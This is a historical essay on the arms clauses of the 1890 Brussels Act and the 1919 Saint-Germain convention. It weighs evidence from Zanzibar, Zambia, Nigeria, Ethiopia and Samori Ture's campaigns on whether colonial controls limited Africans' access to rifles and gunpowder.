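Commerce was the other reason. Cheap flintlocks were a staple of trade on much of the west coast, especially around the Congo estuary, where people fired them at funerals and festivals as well as in war. Merchants exchanged them for palm oil and ivory. Governments also needed money, and they could collect duty only on guns they let in. Under the declaration signed with the Act, powers in the Congo basin could charge duties of up to 10 per cent on imports, which the Berlin treaty of 1885 had forbidden. Germany, Britain and Italy agreed on a flat 5 per cent for their territories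 on the Indian Ocean and, according to the Belgian memorandum, meant to raise it to 10 per cent for firearms and ammunition. A higher duty would also discourage some buyers, and the memorandum treats it as part of the fight against slavery.

The conference made a similar compromise on spirits. It banned them where people did not yet drink them and only taxed them elsewhere, where a ban would have interrupted trade and the supply of labour.

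The exceptions in Article IX do not mention race, so on paper an African could have qualified for a rifle by giving the right guarantees, but a colonial official decided whose guarantees were sufficient. *Race, Sovereignty and Free Trade* (Cooper, 2018) describes arms control in this period as a system for deciding which grades of people could own which grades of weapon. The Act allowed most Africans to buy only flintlocks.

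### One shipment under the British ordinance

The Act did not bind individual traders until each government passed its own law. For British colonies in the zone, the Colonial Office printed a template in April 1892, the *Model Ordinance to carry out the General Act of the Brussels Conference*, with blanks for the colony's name. It shows how the controls were meant to work from day to day.

Suppose a merchant lands 300 flintlocks, 1,000 pounds of trade powder, 20 breech-loading rifles and 5,000 cartridges. He must put all of it in a public warehouse and pay rent at a rate the governor sets. If he takes it to his own store, he faces a fine of up to £100 or up to twelve months in prison, with or without hard labour, and the magistrate may confiscate the goods.

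To sell the flintlocks, the trader needs the governor's written authority, which he gets only after paying any overdue rent. It states how many guns and how much powder he may take, which store he may keep them in, and in which districts he may sell them, excluding any where the slave trade is active. The ordinance forbids him to keep more than 100 pounds of powder in any one place, so he can't move all his powder at once and will need at least ten withdrawals if he has a single store. He must keep anything above 10 pounds in a copper magazine or somewhere equally secure.

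A hundred pounds of powder would still have been enough for 10,000 shots at the charge used in a Snider cartridge, though a trade musket usually took more powder per shot. The limit may have been meant to prevent fires and explosions as much as rebellion.

After six months the merchant had to give the governor a list of his remaining stock and the destinations of the guns and powder he had sold. He did not have to name his customers, which made the ordinance weaker on this point than New Zealand's rules of 1857. If one of his flintlocks later turned up in a forbidden district, an official would have had trouble tracing it back to him.

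The rifles and cartridges stay in the warehouse, because even the governor cannot release them for general sale. A settler may get a rifle for his own use if he satisfies the governor that he will not pass it on. The warehouse officer then registers and stamps the rifle, and the settler receives a five-year licence. If he breaks its terms, he can lose the licence and be fined £50 or jailed for six months. The merchant can also sell to the colony's troops or police, since the governor may supply them as he sees fit.

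The drafters expected people to claim that an illegal rifle had been in the colony all along. So everyone who already owned a gun other than a flintlock had to bring it in for marking by a date the governor would set. After that date, the law treated any unmarked gun as a new import. This was potentially one of the strongest rules in the ordinance because it gave the police a simple test for any rifle they found. But it relied on owners showing their guns to the government, and those with the most to fear from it had little reason to do so.

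With a magistrate's warrant, the police could enter a building, ship or vehicle by force at any hour, including on Sundays. If they found guns, the occupier had to prove that someone else had put them there without his knowledge or consent. Helping a smuggler carried the same penalty as smuggling.

The maximum fine was £100, regardless of the size of the shipment. That would buy 500 of the outdated guns in Liège's warehouses, at four shillings each. The fine could wipe out the profit on a few dozen smuggled rifles, but a merchant with a large cargo had more to fear from confiscation or prison.

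### What the Act left open

The zone covered most of tropical Africa. The Cape, Natal and the Boer republics lay south of it, and the Mediterranean coast and Egypt lay north. Delagoa Bay is about four degrees south of the boundary, so Portugal could legally keep admitting percussion guns from Liège there. But Article XIII required Portugal to stop them from crossing into the zone by land, which was far harder than checking cargo in port.

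Some land inside the zone belonged to no signatory. In June 1894 an MP asked how Britain could control foreigners' guns in places such as Kikuyu country, in what is now Kenya, which was then outside any protectorate. The government replied that it could stop the traffic wherever it had control through local chiefs, and could advise those chiefs to set up a licensing system (Hansard, *HC Deb 11 June 1894*). This gave officials legal justification, but the result depended on the chiefs' willingness to help.

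Each power enforced the Act in its own territory. The Brussels office collected laws and statistics, but the arms articles gave it no power to inspect warehouses or punish governments that ignored the rules. A colony that enforced the rules strictly could lose trade to a neighbour that did not, and the powers did not trust each other. Germany and Britain had traded accusations in 1886 about arms entering each other's colonies, according to Miers, and Germany complained again at the conference.

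The Act's largest gap was that it restricted what entered Africa but not what factories and dealers in Liège or Birmingham made and exported. Keeping rifles out of the interior therefore depended on officials along thousands of miles of African coast and frontier, many of them with few staff, even though a handful of European governments could have stopped the rifles at the port of departure. The arms articles also did not cover powder that Africans made themselves.

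### The convention of 1919

A conference met in Brussels to revise and tighten the arms clauses. On 22 July 1908, Britain, the Congo state, France, Germany, Portugal and Spain signed a protocol prohibiting imports of firearms and ammunition. The protocol survives in the German Federal Archives' *Introduction of firearms and ammunition in Africa*.

The war made the problem much bigger by leaving the victors' armies with huge stocks of surplus weapons to sell. On 10 September 1919 the victors signed a new arms convention at Saint-Germain-en-Laye, near Paris. The Belgian government set out the changes in the Chambre des Représentants' *Projet de loi* (1920). For the first time, members had to prohibit exports of weapons of war, except those they licensed for the needs of a member government. This would have moved part of the control to the countries that made the weapons.

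The drafting commission failed to find a satisfactory definition of the weapons covered by the export ban. Pistols, revolvers and some hunting rifles could serve in war or in private life, and they mattered a great deal to Liège. The commission instead let each exporting government decide whether the ban applied, based on a shipment's size, destination and other circumstances.

The special import zone also grew to cover all of Africa except Algeria, Libya and the Union of South Africa, as well as Transcaucasia, Persia, Arabia and the former Ottoman lands on the Asian mainland. Within it, flintlocks lost their exemption, and trade guns came under the same close supervision as rifles. But the members accepted that officials could reasonably give some Africans permits for modern guns. According to the memorandum, experience had shown that people often needed them for protection and for domestic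 purposes. The need to spell this out suggests that such permits had been rare.

The convention never came into force. Cooper attributes this mainly to the United States' refusal to ratify it. American officials disliked the limits on sales to non-members in Latin America and the duty to report to an office under the League of Nations, and they preferred not to regulate private business. One official thought the convention's real purpose was to weaken resistance to colonial rule.

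The clause that repealed the Brussels Act was in a separate convention signed on the same day, so governments that ratified that convention could end the old arms rules between themselves without bringing the new ones into effect. To avoid this gap, the European powers agreed informally to apply the new rules in Africa and the Middle East anyway.

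## Did the Brussels Act reduce the supply of modern guns and cartridges?

Historians disagree about what the Brussels Act achieved. A common view is that colonial arms control had limited success overall, because governments passed laws they could not enforce. Traders switched routes, flags and contractors when officials obstructed them. Frontiers were long and badly guarded, and people who needed guns for hunting or self-defence had good reason to ignore the rules. Governments tried secret agents, checks on local boats and punitive expeditions, with mixed results.

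Cooper argues that governments implemented the Act more widely than historians have recognised. In *Written evidence from Dr Neil Cooper*, a submission to a British parliamentary committee, he mentions the period's reputation as an age of free trade in arms. He rejects that reputation, arguing that it overlooks extensive efforts to keep firearms from colonial subjects.

Both sides can be right, because Cooper's claim is about laws and administration and the sceptics' is about results. A governor could adopt the *Model Ordinance*, open a warehouse and issue licences while caravans carried guns over an unguarded border hundreds of miles away.

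The Act let dealers sell flintlocks and common powder in much of the zone, so many muskets in a country would not show that it failed. A better test is whether fewer modern rifles and cartridges reached the zone than would have without it.

### Zanzibar before the Act

The most useful figures to start with come from Zanzibar, the island port that supplied much of East Africa. *The Arms Trade in East Africa in the Late Nineteenth Century* (1962) describes the unrestricted arms trade as one of the main problems facing European officials, missionaries and traders in the region. Pawełczak compiled figures for gun imports, mainly from British consular reports. The values are in Maria Theresa thalers, a silver coin used in trade around the Indian Ocean, and the last column gives the average value per gun.

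| Year | Value of guns (thalers) | Number of guns | Thalers per gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1859–60 | 85,830 | 22,780 | 3.8 |
| 1864–65 | 19,280 | 4,820 | 4.0 |
| 1867–68 | 51,750 | 12,937 | 4.0 |
| 1872–73 | 12,000 | 3,000 | 4.0 |
| 1873–74 | 45,000 | 13,000 | 3.5 |
| 1876–77 | 159,790 | 79,895 | 2.0 |
| 1877–78 | 282,340 | 141,170 | 2.0 |
| 1878–79 | 266,000 | 133,000 | 2.0 |
| 1888 | Incomplete | 80,000–100,000 | – |

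Imports rose from about 23,000 guns in 1859–60 to between 80,000 and 100,000 in 1888. Pawełczak estimates that they grew about fivefold, though these figures show an increase closer to fourfold.

Several of these numbers are estimates rather than counts. For 1876–79 Pawełczak divided the total value by an assumed price of about 2 thalers. If guns still cost 3.5 thalers, as in 1873–74, the figure for 1877–78 would fall from 141,000 to about 81,000. The numbers for 1864–65, 1867–68 and 1872–73 work out at 4 thalers a gun, which suggests that somebody derived them in the same way. Part of the 1888 data covers only six months. The growth was real, since the value of imports also more than tripled between 1859–60 and 1877–78. But the number of guns imported in the late 1870s may have been no higher than in 1888.

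The series does not separate muskets from rifles. Pawełczak thinks muzzle-loaders still dominated the market, although breech-loaders that European armies had discarded were arriving from the 1870s. By the 1880s a Winchester, an American repeating rifle, could cost as little as 2 to 2.5 thalers, presumably second-hand. That was less than the 3.25 to 4.25 thalers that a musket that had passed inspection at the Tower of London cost on the coast in the 1840s. In the revolt of 1888–90 one leader, Bwana Heri, defended his fort mainly with breech-loaders, but the men of another, Abushiri, seem to have used mostly older guns, judging by his abandoned camp. So modern rifles were probably still a minority when the Brussels conference opened, but they were spreading.

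It is also unclear where the guns went. Around 1880, caravans took about 30,000 a year to Tabora, a trading town far inland, and its surroundings. Nobody knows how many of the rest stayed on the coast. The Zanzibar figures also leave out guns that came through Portuguese territory in the south and, until the early 1880s, those that smugglers brought from Arabia.

Prices inland show why a ban would be hard to enforce. In the 1880s Arab merchants at Tabora sold two Winchesters to Mirambo, a powerful local ruler, for ivory worth at least 400 thalers on the coast. Pawełczak values these rifles at 5 thalers each, so prices evidently varied. A trader who bought ten such pairs for 100 thalers and lost nine of them to customs officers would still have received four times what he paid, before transport costs. A smuggler could profit from a handful of such sales, although few customers could pay as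 much as Mirambo.

Pawełczak's series stops in 1888, so it doesn't cover the period under the Act. Later figures would also be hard to compare with the earlier ones, because Germany then took over much of the mainland coast and ships could unload at German ports instead.

### German East Africa

Germany had pushed for the Act because of the revolt in this territory, so its officials had a strong reason to enforce it. They restricted guns and powder for a short time, but according to Pawełczak, significant quantities of both then reached the interior again.

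He relies here on Count Gustav Adolf von Götzen, who was governor when the Maji Maji rebellion broke out in 1905 and later published a book about it. Götzen was in a good position to know what the colony imported, but he may have preferred to blame the rebellion on the supply of guns rather than on his government's treatment of the people who rebelled.

The rebellion gives a rough idea of who had guns. The Matumbi, who lived fairly near the coast, made significant use of firearms. One commander reportedly led 2,000 men with guns, though Pawełczak suspects this is an exaggeration. The Ngindo still fought with bows and poisoned arrows. They had little experience with muskets before German rule, so their lack of guns in 1905 may have had nothing to do with the Act. Leaders who owned rifles gained a higher rank, which suggests rifles were still fairly rare.

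Some of the renewed supply may have been legal flintlocks and trade powder, but Pawełczak does not say how much. A supply of mostly muskets would be roughly what the Germans had agreed to in Brussels, even if they later regretted it, whereas many rifles and cartridges would mean that enforcement had broken down.

At least one manufacturer still expected to sell modern guns in Africa. In the 1890s a Spanish factory made cheap imitations of the Winchester, which Pawełczak cites as an example of weapons made for the African market. But the factory may have intended them for Morocco, which was much closer to Spain and lay outside the zone.

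### North-western Zambia

Far more evidence of enforcement survives from what is now north-western Zambia, on the border with Angola. The British South Africa Company, a private company with a royal charter, governed this area until the 1920s. Macola (2010), in *Reassessing the Significance of Firearms in Central Africa*, traces the area's guns through travellers' accounts and the company's records.

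Few of the guns in Barotseland, the Lozi kingdom on the upper Zambezi, were modern before the Act. In 1875 the Czech explorer Emil Holub estimated how many guns had recently entered the kingdom. His figures add up to about 2,270, of which 2,000 were ordinary flintlock or percussion muskets and only ten were breech-loaders. Later, two Europeans who wanted concessions from the Lozi king, Lewanika, gave him considerable quantities of Martini-Henrys, a British breech-loading rifle, with ammunition. The first did so in 1889 and the second in 1890, the year the powers signed the Act.

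The company did not ban unlicensed imports of guns, powder and ammunition until September 1901, ten years after the Act came into force. Even then, Africans could own guns without a licence. The company treated the whole territory as if Lewanika had ceded it by treaty, which one of its officials later called a fiction. In neighbouring North-Eastern Rhodesia, which the company also ran, new regulations that year disarmed nearly all Africans.

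The import ban had little effect at first. Traders from Angola, whom local people called Mambari, had been selling guns in the region for about a century. Portuguese officials barely controlled eastern Angola, and the British suspected some of them of profiting from the trade. Britain and Portugal disagreed about where the border was until 1905. A trader who saw a British patrol coming could retreat to the disputed land, where the patrol would not follow for fear of a diplomatic incident.

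The trade was especially heavy around Kasempa, where the company opened a police post in 1902. The next year a police officer named Macaulay broke up two caravans. He confiscated about 50 guns and 100 bags of gunpowder, probably on that occasion. At another camp the police destroyed three guns and took 14 bags of powder. Macaulay complained that local people would not tell him where the traders were. He thought every man had a gun and many had two or three.

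In 1906 another official marched into the neighbouring Lunda country and found three stores full of forbidden goods, as well as empty powder canisters. The traders were reportedly exchanging guns, powder and percussion caps for slaves, ivory and rubber. The Act put percussion caps in the same forbidden class as cartridges.

Policing improved after the King of Italy settled the border dispute in 1905. In July 1911 officials in Barotseland caught a trader called Ferreira with 65 guns and a large supply of ammunition, and expelled him. When he came back a few months later, they confiscated his stock and burned down his camp. Macola finds that the gun-runners were in retreat everywhere by the early 1910s. The company had largely closed this route, but not until about twenty years after the Act came into force.

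By then, thousands of guns were already in the country. In 1912 the district commissioner at Kasempa asked for at least 400 police to disarm his district. He wanted to detain all the chiefs until their people handed over their guns and powder. His superior thought this would start a fight and proposed gradual registration instead, but the government shelved that too. It returned to the problem only after the failed arms convention of 1919. The convention prompted a law, published in January 1923, that required Africans to have written permission for a gun.

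Officials expected trouble among the Kaonde, who used muzzle-loaders as a kind of money in marriages, inheritances and compensation payments. One official compared registering their guns to registering every change of ownership of gold and silver coins in Britain. About 4,000 Kaonde in one sub-district owned guns. In another sub-district, Mwinilunga, officials had issued permits for 600 guns after a year, although the commissioner was fairly sure that there were more than 3,000.

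Harsh penalties discouraged registration. In 1924 officials in Kasempa began to punish anyone with an unregistered muzzle-loader with two months' hard labour and the loss of the gun. Owners hid their guns and registration stopped. After officials took a milder approach in 1925, people registered another 669 guns.

The seizures Macola describes add up to a few hundred guns at most, including about 100 that a police patrol took in 1923. Officials thought two sub-districts alone had at least 7,000. But most of the guns that concerned them were muzzle-loaders, so this is weak evidence that modern rifles were getting past the controls.

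A request from Lewanika suggests that modern ammunition was much scarcer than trade powder, though this is only one case. In 1903 he persuaded the company to order 4,000 rounds, for Martini-Henrys and other guns, to distribute among his trusted councillors. The company called this a "very marked concession" and hoped it would end the illegal traffic in powder and cartridges. At 50 rounds per rifle, 4,000 would supply 80 men for one battle. If smugglers had been selling plenty of cartridges, the king would have had less need to ask, and the gift would have done less to keep his councillors loyal.

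### Nigeria

In Nigeria the British turned the Act's distinction between flintlocks and better guns into a lasting system. Aderinto (2018), in *Guns and Society in Colonial Nigeria*, describes two sets of rules. Any Nigerian could own a "Dane gun", the local name for a flintlock musket, for an annual licence fee, which the government eventually dropped. Only educated Nigerians and government-recognised chiefs could hope to own any other kind of gun.

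The authorities restricted shotguns as arms of precision, even though they normally have smooth barrels. Shotguns were easier to use than muskets and cost more, so they became a mark of social class among the new Nigerian elite.

By the 1920s the British estimated that Nigerians owned around 500,000 Dane guns. The government's attempts to limit their spread failed, and it effectively stopped counting them. It had little financial reason to try harder, because it made money from the gunpowder trade and licences.

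The Act clearly failed in Nigeria if its purpose was to limit the total number of guns. But its terms allowed the half a million flintlocks there, which threatened colonial troops much less than as many rifles would have. Licensing by class and education may also have been easier to enforce than a complete ban, since influential people could get a better gun legally and had less reason to support smugglers.

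The number of restricted guns would be a better measure of success, but a licence register counts only the owners who registered. The colonial government tightened the rules on precision weapons again in response to political and ethnic violence during decolonisation, which suggests it no longer thought the existing rules were enough.

### Ethiopia

Ethiopia lay inside the zone, but it also joined the Act. Its emperor, Menelik II, could therefore claim a member government's rights to arm its own forces and to import weapons for them through a neighbour's territory. He had no port because European powers held the nearby coast.

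Rifles and cartridges reached Ethiopia through French and Italian possessions on and near the Red Sea. Italy supplied arms to Menelik while it hoped to control him, then claimed that Ethiopia was an Italian protectorate. That status would have let Italy decide which arms he received, but Menelik rejected the claim. France had its own reasons to deal with him as an independent ruler.

On 1 March 1896 Menelik's army defeated an Italian invasion force at Adwa, in northern Ethiopia. The Act had not disarmed the African state best able to resist conquest, mainly because an independent government could buy modern weapons openly and rival European powers were willing to sell them. Smuggling was only a small part of the reason.

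The rifles' contribution to the victory is harder to judge, because the Italians were also heavily outnumbered and their columns lost touch with each other in difficult country. The historian Richard Reid, whose work on nineteenth-century warfare Pawełczak disputes for other parts of East Africa, argues that guns were of secondary importance in Ethiopian warfare, even though the country imported relatively large numbers. He says they replaced spears only very slowly. But even a large army with only spears would have had a much harder time against Italian rifles and artillery.

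Colonised peoples could not use this exemption. King Lewanika, who was not a party to the Act, had to ask a company for 4,000 cartridges.

### Fewer guns, worse guns or new routes

There is little sign that the Act reduced the total number of guns entering Africa. Around 1900, Belgium's gun trade with the continent was estimated at £80,000 a year, more than a tenth of the country's gun exports. At four shillings each, the price of Liège's outdated stock in 1890, that would have bought 400,000 guns. The number entering the Act's zone was probably lower, because many guns cost more and some went elsewhere in Africa. Even so, the Belgian industry would not have been selling on this scale if it had lost its African customers.

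There is a stronger case that the Act kept African guns worse than they would otherwise have been. Muzzle-loaders were still the usual gun in Nigeria and north-western Zambia in the 1920s, more than thirty years after European armies had adopted magazine rifles. On the East African coast, second-hand Winchesters cost less in the 1880s than muskets had in the 1840s. If price had been the only obstacle, modern rifles should have spread much further by the 1920s.

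Other factors could explain the muskets. They were easier to supply and mend locally, and one bought in 1880 could still work in 1920. A cheap rifle was also a poor purchase for anyone who could not get cartridges, though the Act may be part of the reason cartridges were hard to get.

The trade also moved. Angolan caravans kept supplying north-western Zambia for at least a decade after the Act came into force, and Muscat, an Arabian port outside the zone, became a major arms market in the 1890s. Longer routes could still raise prices and make deliveries less reliable, so the controls were not useless. But moderately higher costs would not have stopped smugglers who could earn many times what they had paid for a rifle on the coast.

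None of this evidence gives a reliable estimate of how many rifles the Act kept out. Smugglers had reason to avoid keeping records, and the number of seizures depends on policing as well as on how many guns were traded. Around Kasempa, the police began to confiscate guns soon after they opened a post, but the same trade in a district without police would have led to no seizures.

Colonial conquest also coincided with the controls. Europeans defeated African armies and took their weapons, and they suppressed the slave trade that had paid for many of the guns. Rulers who had bought rifles for their soldiers could no longer do so. These changes would have reduced the number of modern guns in African hands even without the Brussels Act.

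The two halves of Northern Rhodesia are perhaps the closest to a fair comparison, since one company ran both. It disarmed most Africans in the north-east, while in the north-west thousands of guns were still in use twenty years later. This suggests that determined officials could make a large difference, but the regions also differed in other ways. According to an earlier historian whom Macola cites, guns had become common in the north-east only in the 1880s. The north-west had imported them for much longer, bordered Angola and had a king whose treaty the company did not want to upset.

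## Did a shortage of powder disable the guns that Africans already owned?

The Sultanate of Zanzibar is a better test of how a powder shortage affects muskets than the Brussels Act, which left the trade in common gunpowder legal across much of its zone. Zanzibar was not a European colony, but it tried to keep gunpowder from non-Muslims on its mainland coast before Germany and Britain took over that coast.

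### Zanzibar's powder ban

The sultans depended on income from caravans, which brought ivory and slaves to the coast along routes that wars and bandits often threatened. To protect the routes, they restricted, and sometimes banned, the supply of powder to non-Muslims. Pawełczak contrasts this policy with that of many other parts of Africa. The sultans' dense network of customs posts and garrisons allowed them to enforce it at least partly.

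Zanzibar had plenty of powder. It imported 60,000 kilograms in 1859–60, enough for about 13 million shots at the charge used in a Snider cartridge, though a musket usually took more. The value of its powder imports was three times as high in 1877–78, but fell by half the next year. A mainland village might therefore have had no powder even when Zanzibar had tons of it.

Pawełczak describes the shortage in the coastal region as acute. On the lower Ruvu river, close to the caravan routes, guns were still rare in the 1870s. He writes that most of the Mijikenda peoples, who had traded with Mombasa for generations, used only bows until the end of the pre-colonial period. But his source is an 1847 letter from a missionary, and elsewhere he says that some Mijikenda seem to have had muskets.

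People broke the ban in several ways, and some of the worst offenders were the officials who were supposed to enforce it. Zanzibari governors gave guns and powder to non-Muslim allies when they needed help against rebels. Christian missions armed settlements of freed slaves. Dissidents from the old coastal families armed runaway slaves who agreed to fight for them. Peoples with relatives in the Swahili towns could usually get some powder, and the Digo, a Mijikenda people, got theirs by selling slaves.

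Good relations with the sultan also helped. The couple who ruled Simbamweni, a fortified caravan town near present-day Morogoro, never became Muslims, but their alliance with him in the 1870s and 1880s made powder easier to get. The ban seems to have worked partly as patronage. It denied powder to people without connections on the coast, and the sultan could relax it for those he found useful.

He had almost no control over the deeper interior. In the late 1850s Burton thought the Arab merchants around Tabora were too careful to arm their neighbours. They gave old guns to local chiefs, but even the most powerful rarely received more than three. Less than twenty years later another explorer, Verney Cameron, estimated that in most villages he passed at least half the men would carry muskets into battle.

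The merchants had changed their minds because the trade was very profitable. In the 1860s a trader in the remote interior could exchange 15 pounds of powder, worth 2.55 thalers, for ivory worth 60 thalers on the coast. Some merchants swore revenge on anyone who sold weapons to local people, but the sales continued.

As a result, powder was sometimes scarcer within a few days' walk of the ports than hundreds of miles inland. The effect of the ban is hard to measure because hunters had already killed most of the elephants near the coast. People there had little ivory to offer, so merchants had good reason to carry their powder past them even if the law had allowed them to sell it there. Poverty might have caused some of the shortage even without the ban.

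### Fighting with little powder

Learning to shoot uses up powder and bullets. Pawełczak considers lack of training the main reason that East Africans got so little out of their guns, and he blames this largely on Zanzibar's restrictions. However, the coastal Swahili, who had the easiest access to powder, were not considered good shots either. One missionary described them firing their muskets without aiming and running away as soon as one of them fell. His tone is patronising, but his account is some evidence that more powder did not automatically lead to more practice.

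Many people also used too much powder, typically about twice the necessary charge, and put the bullet straight on top of it without a wad. Some used blasting powder meant for mines, which ruined the gun after a few shots. To avoid the recoil, they held the gun in both hands away from the shoulder, so they could hardly aim. But a loud shot could frighten opponents who had little experience of guns, so the noise may have been worth the extra powder.

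A gun without powder might still have deterred an enemy who didn't know its owner had none. Near what is now the border between Kenya and Tanzania, a traveller saw men parading with long muskets and huge powder horns that contained neither powder nor bullets.

The best account of how an army coped with a shortage of powder comes from the Kilindi state in the Usambara Mountains of north-eastern Tanzania. Its chronicler, Abdallah bin Hemedi, had dealt in arms and powder for the Kilindi rulers and took part in many of the wars. He describes chiefs sending trusted men to the coast with livestock and ivory. At the port of Pangani, a royal envoy collected powder and flints from the Swahili notables. Each gave what he could spare, rather than an amount that matched the payment, as a favour to the ruler and could ask for one in return.

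Sending an envoy for powder took a long time, and he could not be sure how much he would bring back. The only other source was a defeated enemy's stock, so the Kilindi regarded powder as the best booty a war could provide.

The shortage probably contributed to at least one defeat. In 1867 Semboja, a son of the former king Kimweri II, used mercenaries to destroy the Kilindi capital, and the civil war that followed lasted until the early 1890s. At one point the Bonde people rebelled under a rival claimant to the throne and fought Semboja's allies for three days. According to the chronicle, the allies lost because the rebellion was too large and because they had run out of powder, shot and flints.

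Pawełczak suggests that the rebels had more powder because their headquarters were closer to the coast and they had better connections there, mainly through conversion to Islam. If so, Zanzibar's religious rule may have affected the outcome of a war that the sultan's army was not fighting in. But the rebels also outnumbered their opponents. And Semboja's allies ran out of shot too, which was much easier to replace than powder, so they may have brought too little of both for three days of shooting.

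The Chagga of Kilimanjaro organised their armies so that running out of powder would weaken them but not stop them from fighting. They lived in about twenty chiefdoms, which rarely had more than 5,000 people. By the 1880s guns made up half the weapons in two of the strongest, Moshi and Kibosho, but ammunition was too scarce for them to give up spears and bows. When Moshi's army attacked, about 100 archers shot first to confuse the enemy. The gunmen fired from the flanks, while spearmen stood ready to repel a counterattack.

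Other peoples relied mainly on spears and copied the tactics of neighbours who had succeeded with them. The Hehe and the Mbunga imitated the Ngoni, and the Kikuyu imitated the Maasai. Pawełczak sees this as a typical response among people who suffered raids and could not get guns or powder. Spearmen could defeat musketeers even when the musketeers had plenty of powder. When a caravan opened fire, Maasai warriors threw themselves to the ground behind their shields, then charged while the caravan's men were reloading.

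Defenders behind a wall could make a small supply last much longer. The Arab trader Tippu Tip, also known as al-Murjebi, described besieging Chief Kasanura's village in what is now north-western Tanzania. The village had streams on three sides, two palisades with sand packed into the gaps to stop bullets, and openings for muskets. The defenders shot only when the attackers came close to the outer palisade. They held out for more than six weeks against a force with far more guns, until Tippu Tip built a wheeled tower that let his men shoot over the fence.

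The Yeke state, in the Katanga region of what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, was more vulnerable because it had built its power on guns. Its founder, Msiri, arrived in the 1850s and used imported firearms to trade in slaves and ivory. *Guns in African History* (Stapleton, 2018) reviews evidence from Macola's book *The Gun in Central Africa* that the Yeke never learned to make gunpowder and so depended on deliveries from outside. Yeke power declined when the Sanga, whom the Yeke had long preyed on, rebelled and blocked those deliveries.

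The Yeke state recovered after the Belgians arrived, took on the Yeke as auxiliary troops and gave them guns and ammunition. This sequence is stronger evidence than the Kilindi battle, because the Yeke weakened when their supply stopped and recovered when it resumed. But it does not isolate the effect of powder, because a rebellion would have hurt the Yeke even if they had kept their supplies, and the Belgians were a powerful ally as well as a source of ammunition. Stapleton, who criticises much of Macola's book, still considers this chapter well researched.

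### Making powder locally

People who could make their own powder had less to fear from a blockade. The Kimbu of central Tanzania made theirs in the nineteenth century, though Pawełczak gives no figures for how much they made or how well it worked. It is unclear why so few of their neighbours did the same. Sulphur may have been hard to get, since even the powder-makers of the western Sudan had to buy it from traders.

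In Katanga, local production came much later. According to Stapleton, guns were so hard to obtain by the 1930s that people built old-style muskets from scrap and industrial parts. They made powder from charcoal and imported saltpetre. This made them more dependent on imports than the western Sudanese, who had to import only the sulphur, a much smaller part of the mixture. Blocking saltpetre imports could have prevented most powder-making in Katanga, at least until people found a local source.

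In colonial Nigeria, owners of flintlocks depended on huge quantities of imported gunpowder, so the British could potentially have limited the use of these guns by restricting the supply, but they preferred to make money from the powder. During the Second World War, they supplied it to Nigerians in exchange for rubber and palm oil, which Britain needed for the war.

### Samori's rifles and cartridges

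Samori Ture had the most ambitious programme of local manufacture, and he also bought modern weapons from abroad. When he first fought the French in 1882, his army mainly carried muskets from Freetown, the port of British Sierra Leone. A few years later the French traveller Binger saw eighteen picked men whom Samori called his riflemen. Only eight of them had even a Gras or a Chassepot, French breech-loaders that the French army was already replacing.

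According to *Firearms, Horses and Samorian army Organization 1870–1898*, Samori replaced the muskets with breech-loaders and repeating rifles between mid-1891 and mid-1892. He negotiated directly with traders in Freetown, which was inside the zone covered by the Brussels Act. The Act came into force during those months. In *Technological Resistance*, a master's thesis on West African armies, Harvey (2020) argues that the Act made it harder for Samori to get guns but that European traders ignored it and kept supplying him. Most of his ammunition came from Spandau, near Berlin.

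The new rifles made a noticeable difference. Étienne Péroz, a French officer, had once written that Samori's men had no chance of hitting anything beyond thirty paces. He later came under fire from 700 yards and found it quite accurate. Samori's army included men who had served in French colonial units, so better training may explain some of the improvement. Still, his men could hardly have learned to shoot at that distance without a good supply of cartridges.

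Samori employed more than 400 blacksmiths, according to Harvey, and sent some of his gunsmiths to study at the French armoury in Saint-Louis, Senegal. The smiths spent much of their time building one working gun from the parts of several broken ones. They also copied the Gras rifle well enough for the army to keep relying on it.

Samori's smiths worked slowly, though. The only figure for their output, about twelve guns a week, comes from a popular history article by Sea Lion Press, which is a weak source. If the figure is right, they made about 620 guns a year. Samori had at least 30,000 soldiers in 1887–88, so giving each of them a new gun would have taken at least 48 years. The workshops were probably more valuable for repairs, which kept imported rifles in use.

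Harvey gives no figure for cartridges, but the store that the French captured at Tukoro offers some evidence. Besides the 80,000 cartridge cases, it reportedly held 50,000 kilograms of powder. Filling all the cases with the Snider's charge would have taken about 360 kilograms, less than one per cent of that powder. The French officers' accounts differ slightly, and they may have exaggerated, but even a tenth of the reported powder would have been far more than enough to fill the cases.

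So Samori was not short of powder for his rifles. If anything other than time limited how many cartridge cases his workshops could refill, it was most likely a lack of primers. He also kept buying German ammunition, which suggests that the workshops could not supply the army on their own.

From 1892 the French advance partly cut Samori off from Freetown, and that year the French seized repeating rifles bound for him. He moved his state east and spent much of the next five years looking for new suppliers. Arms reached him along existing trade routes through the Ivory Coast and the Gold Coast, now Ghana. In 1894 a French officer was killed when he surprised a convoy bringing weapons from Monrovia, in Liberia. The French had made it harder for Samori to get ammunition, but he kept finding other ports and fought on until they captured him in 1898.

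### Powder or other causes?

Historians disagree about how much guns mattered in these wars. Richard Reid argues that guns did not fundamentally change warfare in East Africa. In his view, they lost importance because opponents learned to neutralise them or because powder and ammunition ran short. He also argues that a musket often gave its owner more prestige than military power, and he thinks that Buganda, a kingdom in what is now Uganda, held back its army by making a cult of the gun.

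Macola puts more weight on what guns meant to people. He argues that the Ngoni rejected them because men proved themselves and rose in society by fighting hand to hand, and guns threatened that order. If he is right, plenty of powder would not have persuaded the Ngoni to adopt guns. Stapleton objects that Macola used no Ngoni sources and did no fieldwork among the Ngoni, and thinks their tactics and environment were probably also very important. The Maasai and the kingdom of Rwanda had developed ways to beat raiders who had muskets, so people could have had sound military reasons to keep their spears.

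Pawełczak thinks guns became steadily more important in the 400-kilometre strip behind the coast. He finds that armies with many guns and enough powder, ammunition and flints usually did better than those without. He and Reid disagree less than it may appear, partly because they studied mostly different areas. Reid also lists scarce powder among the reasons guns declined, which fits Pawełczak's explanation of why so many people near the coast did without them.

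Pawełczak reports that Africans who served in colonial armies, which had plenty of ammunition and instructors, readily learned to use and maintain rifles. This suggests that supply and training mattered more than culture. But some soldiers from Portuguese East Africa who served under the Germans distrusted their Mausers and fought with spears and shields taken from dead Mbunga. Colonial armies also issued better guns than most Africans could buy, so powder was not the only difference.

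Poor guns were a serious problem in themselves. An agent for a Hamburg trading firm reported that muskets sold by his company had killed 30 people in Kilwa, a port in the south of the sultanate. The buyers may have exaggerated the number, but a Kilindi king, Kimweri III, also died of a wound from a faulty gun. Even men with plenty of powder had good reason to hold their muskets away from their faces if they expected them to burst.

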